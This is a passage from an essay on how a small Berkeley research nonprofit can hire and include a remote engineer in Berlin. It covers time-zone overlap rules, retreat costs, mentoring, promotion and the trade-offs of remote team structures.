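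A person in New York fits that preference best, because a nine-to-five day there overlaps with Berkeley's for five hours and London's for three. She can pass questions between colleagues in those two cities, whose working hours don't overlap. Chauvin and colleagues cite research by Mell and others, who found that people in this position on global teams produced less work but of higher quality.

The engineer in Berlin would get less from office access than an American colleague, because she may not do her ordinary job there as a visitor. Retreats would suit her better. If each trip cost $2,500, three a year would come to $7,500, slightly more than the annual fee for employing her through an EOR.

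FAR.AI sets its overlap rules by job. It has asked engineers to overlap with two hours of the Berkeley working day. When it advertised for its first in-house recruiter, it required at least five hours' overlap with Pacific time, according to *Recruiter*. The difference makes sense because an engineer can write code alone for most of the day, while a recruiter has to interview candidates and talk to hiring managers. With a normal Berkeley day, a five-hour rule would keep someone in Berlin at work until 23:00, so it favours people in the Americas.

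The engineer and her manager could apply the two-hour rule only on Tuesdays and Thursdays, with a fixed call each day, and leave her other evenings free except in an emergency. Her manager in Berkeley could also take a turn at the inconvenient hours by starting at 7:00 once a week, so that the call begins at 16:00 in Berlin.

It is harder to decide how the Berkeley team should work on the other three days. If all ten people in a meeting join from their own laptops, the engineer takes part on equal terms, but the retailer's experience suggests that the others will help each other less. The nonprofit could hold the two joint meetings online and the rest in person, provided that the team writes down any decision it makes in person about her work and gives her a day to object.

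Larger employers can reduce the need for calls by giving each office its own subject, as Anthropic has largely done in Zurich with multimodal models. The people who need to talk most then sit together. But an office may lose its purpose if the company drops its subject.

Apollo Research, where staff work in the office by default, also pays for company-wide retreats. Staff split between two offices eight time zones apart need retreats almost as much as those in a remote organisation do.

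### Mentoring, promotion and informal knowledge

Distance tends to push junior researchers out of planning. Lin and colleagues found that when two authors worked in the same city, a large gap in their citation counts made little difference to how likely they were to conceive the research together. When team members were far apart, the chance fell from 33% for authors with similar counts to 23% when one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other. A well-known researcher in Berkeley may discuss half-formed ideas with a junior colleague over lunch, but is more likely to send finished instructions to one in Berlin.

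The nonprofit can prevent this by giving the engineer a research question as well as software to build. She might decide how to measure whether a model can find flaws in other people's code, propose the tests and defend them in a meeting. She can also cite this work when she applies for promotion or an O-1 visa.

Her manager should assign her reviewers instead of waiting for her to ask. When the retailer's engineers lost contact with their teammates, women received feedback from 14.7% fewer people, while the change for men was negligible. If she had two assigned reviewers and one of them changed every month, she would meet most of the team within a year. A colleague should also visit her in Berlin during her first few weeks.

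The effect on promotion depends on how much time people spend away. The hybrid trial at Trip.com found no effect. In an earlier trial at the same company, call-centre staff who worked from home four days a week performed 13% better but won fewer promotions than their performance would have predicted. An engineer who is never in the office has more reason to worry about promotion. Evening calls can add to the unfairness, because a manager may mistake being available at 20:00 for commitment, and people with children are less often free then. The nonprofit should judge the engineer on what she finishes and tell her before she accepts the job whether someone in Berlin can ever lead the team.

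Staff who work remotely miss what their colleagues never write down. Everyone in Berkeley may know that an old test gives unreliable results, or that a partner lab dislikes surprises, because they heard it in the corridor. Confidentiality makes this worse, because a team that discusses an unreleased model's answers in a channel closed to an engineer abroad will probably discuss ordinary matters there too. The team should keep a separate channel for confidential material and do everything else where she can read it.

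### One person, a group of four or a fully remote organisation

The table compares the engineer working alone in Berlin with four researchers who share an office there and with an organisation where nobody works at a hub.

| | One remote hire | Four people in one city | Fully remote organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick help during her day | Almost none from her team | From three colleagues | Depends on who is awake |
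| Evening calls | She takes all of them | The group can share them | Spread across the staff |
| Suits | An experienced person with a clear task | A project that the group can run itself | People who write well and need little supervision |
| Main weakness | Others forget to include her | The group drifts away from the hub | Few contacts between projects |
| Early signs of failure | She hears of decisions after they are final; only one person reviews her code | Both offices build the same tool; all news passes through one person | New staff leave early; the same people always stay up late |

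Hiring a single researcher abroad is the cheapest option to try, but a researcher working alone is also the easiest to neglect. Her manager can check once a month how many people reviewed her code, how long she waited for the first comment and how many evenings she worked. A sudden drop in how many questions she asks is a worse sign than a large number of questions. She may have learned the job, but she may also have given up on getting answers in time.

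Four people in one city can help each other every day and review each other's work before the workday starts in Berkeley. Only one of them needs to join most of the evening calls, but that person easily becomes a bottleneck, so the job should rotate. The group also needs a project of its own. If it only carries out tasks from Berkeley, its members will still wait until evening for every decision, and may start to talk about their Berkeley colleagues as "them". Renting an office for the group would bring the tax problems of a permanent establishment, and four salaries are a large commitment for an organisation of 30.

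In a fully remote organisation, nobody misses conversations in the office, and every decision has to be written down. An existing Berkeley team would have to give up its office to gain that equality, which is a lot to ask for the sake of one colleague. Retreats would also be a major expense. Three a year for 30 people, at $2,500 per person each time, would cost $225,000, more than the nonprofit would pay to employ the engineer. If the nonprofit cancels them to save money, people may stay productive on their own projects for months but stop hearing about anyone else's, and two teams may learn only at a conference that they have been working on the same question.

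If after three months the engineer still hears about decisions late, another weekly call is unlikely to help. Her manager should give her a project that she can run from Berlin, or the nonprofit should hire a second person there to work with her.
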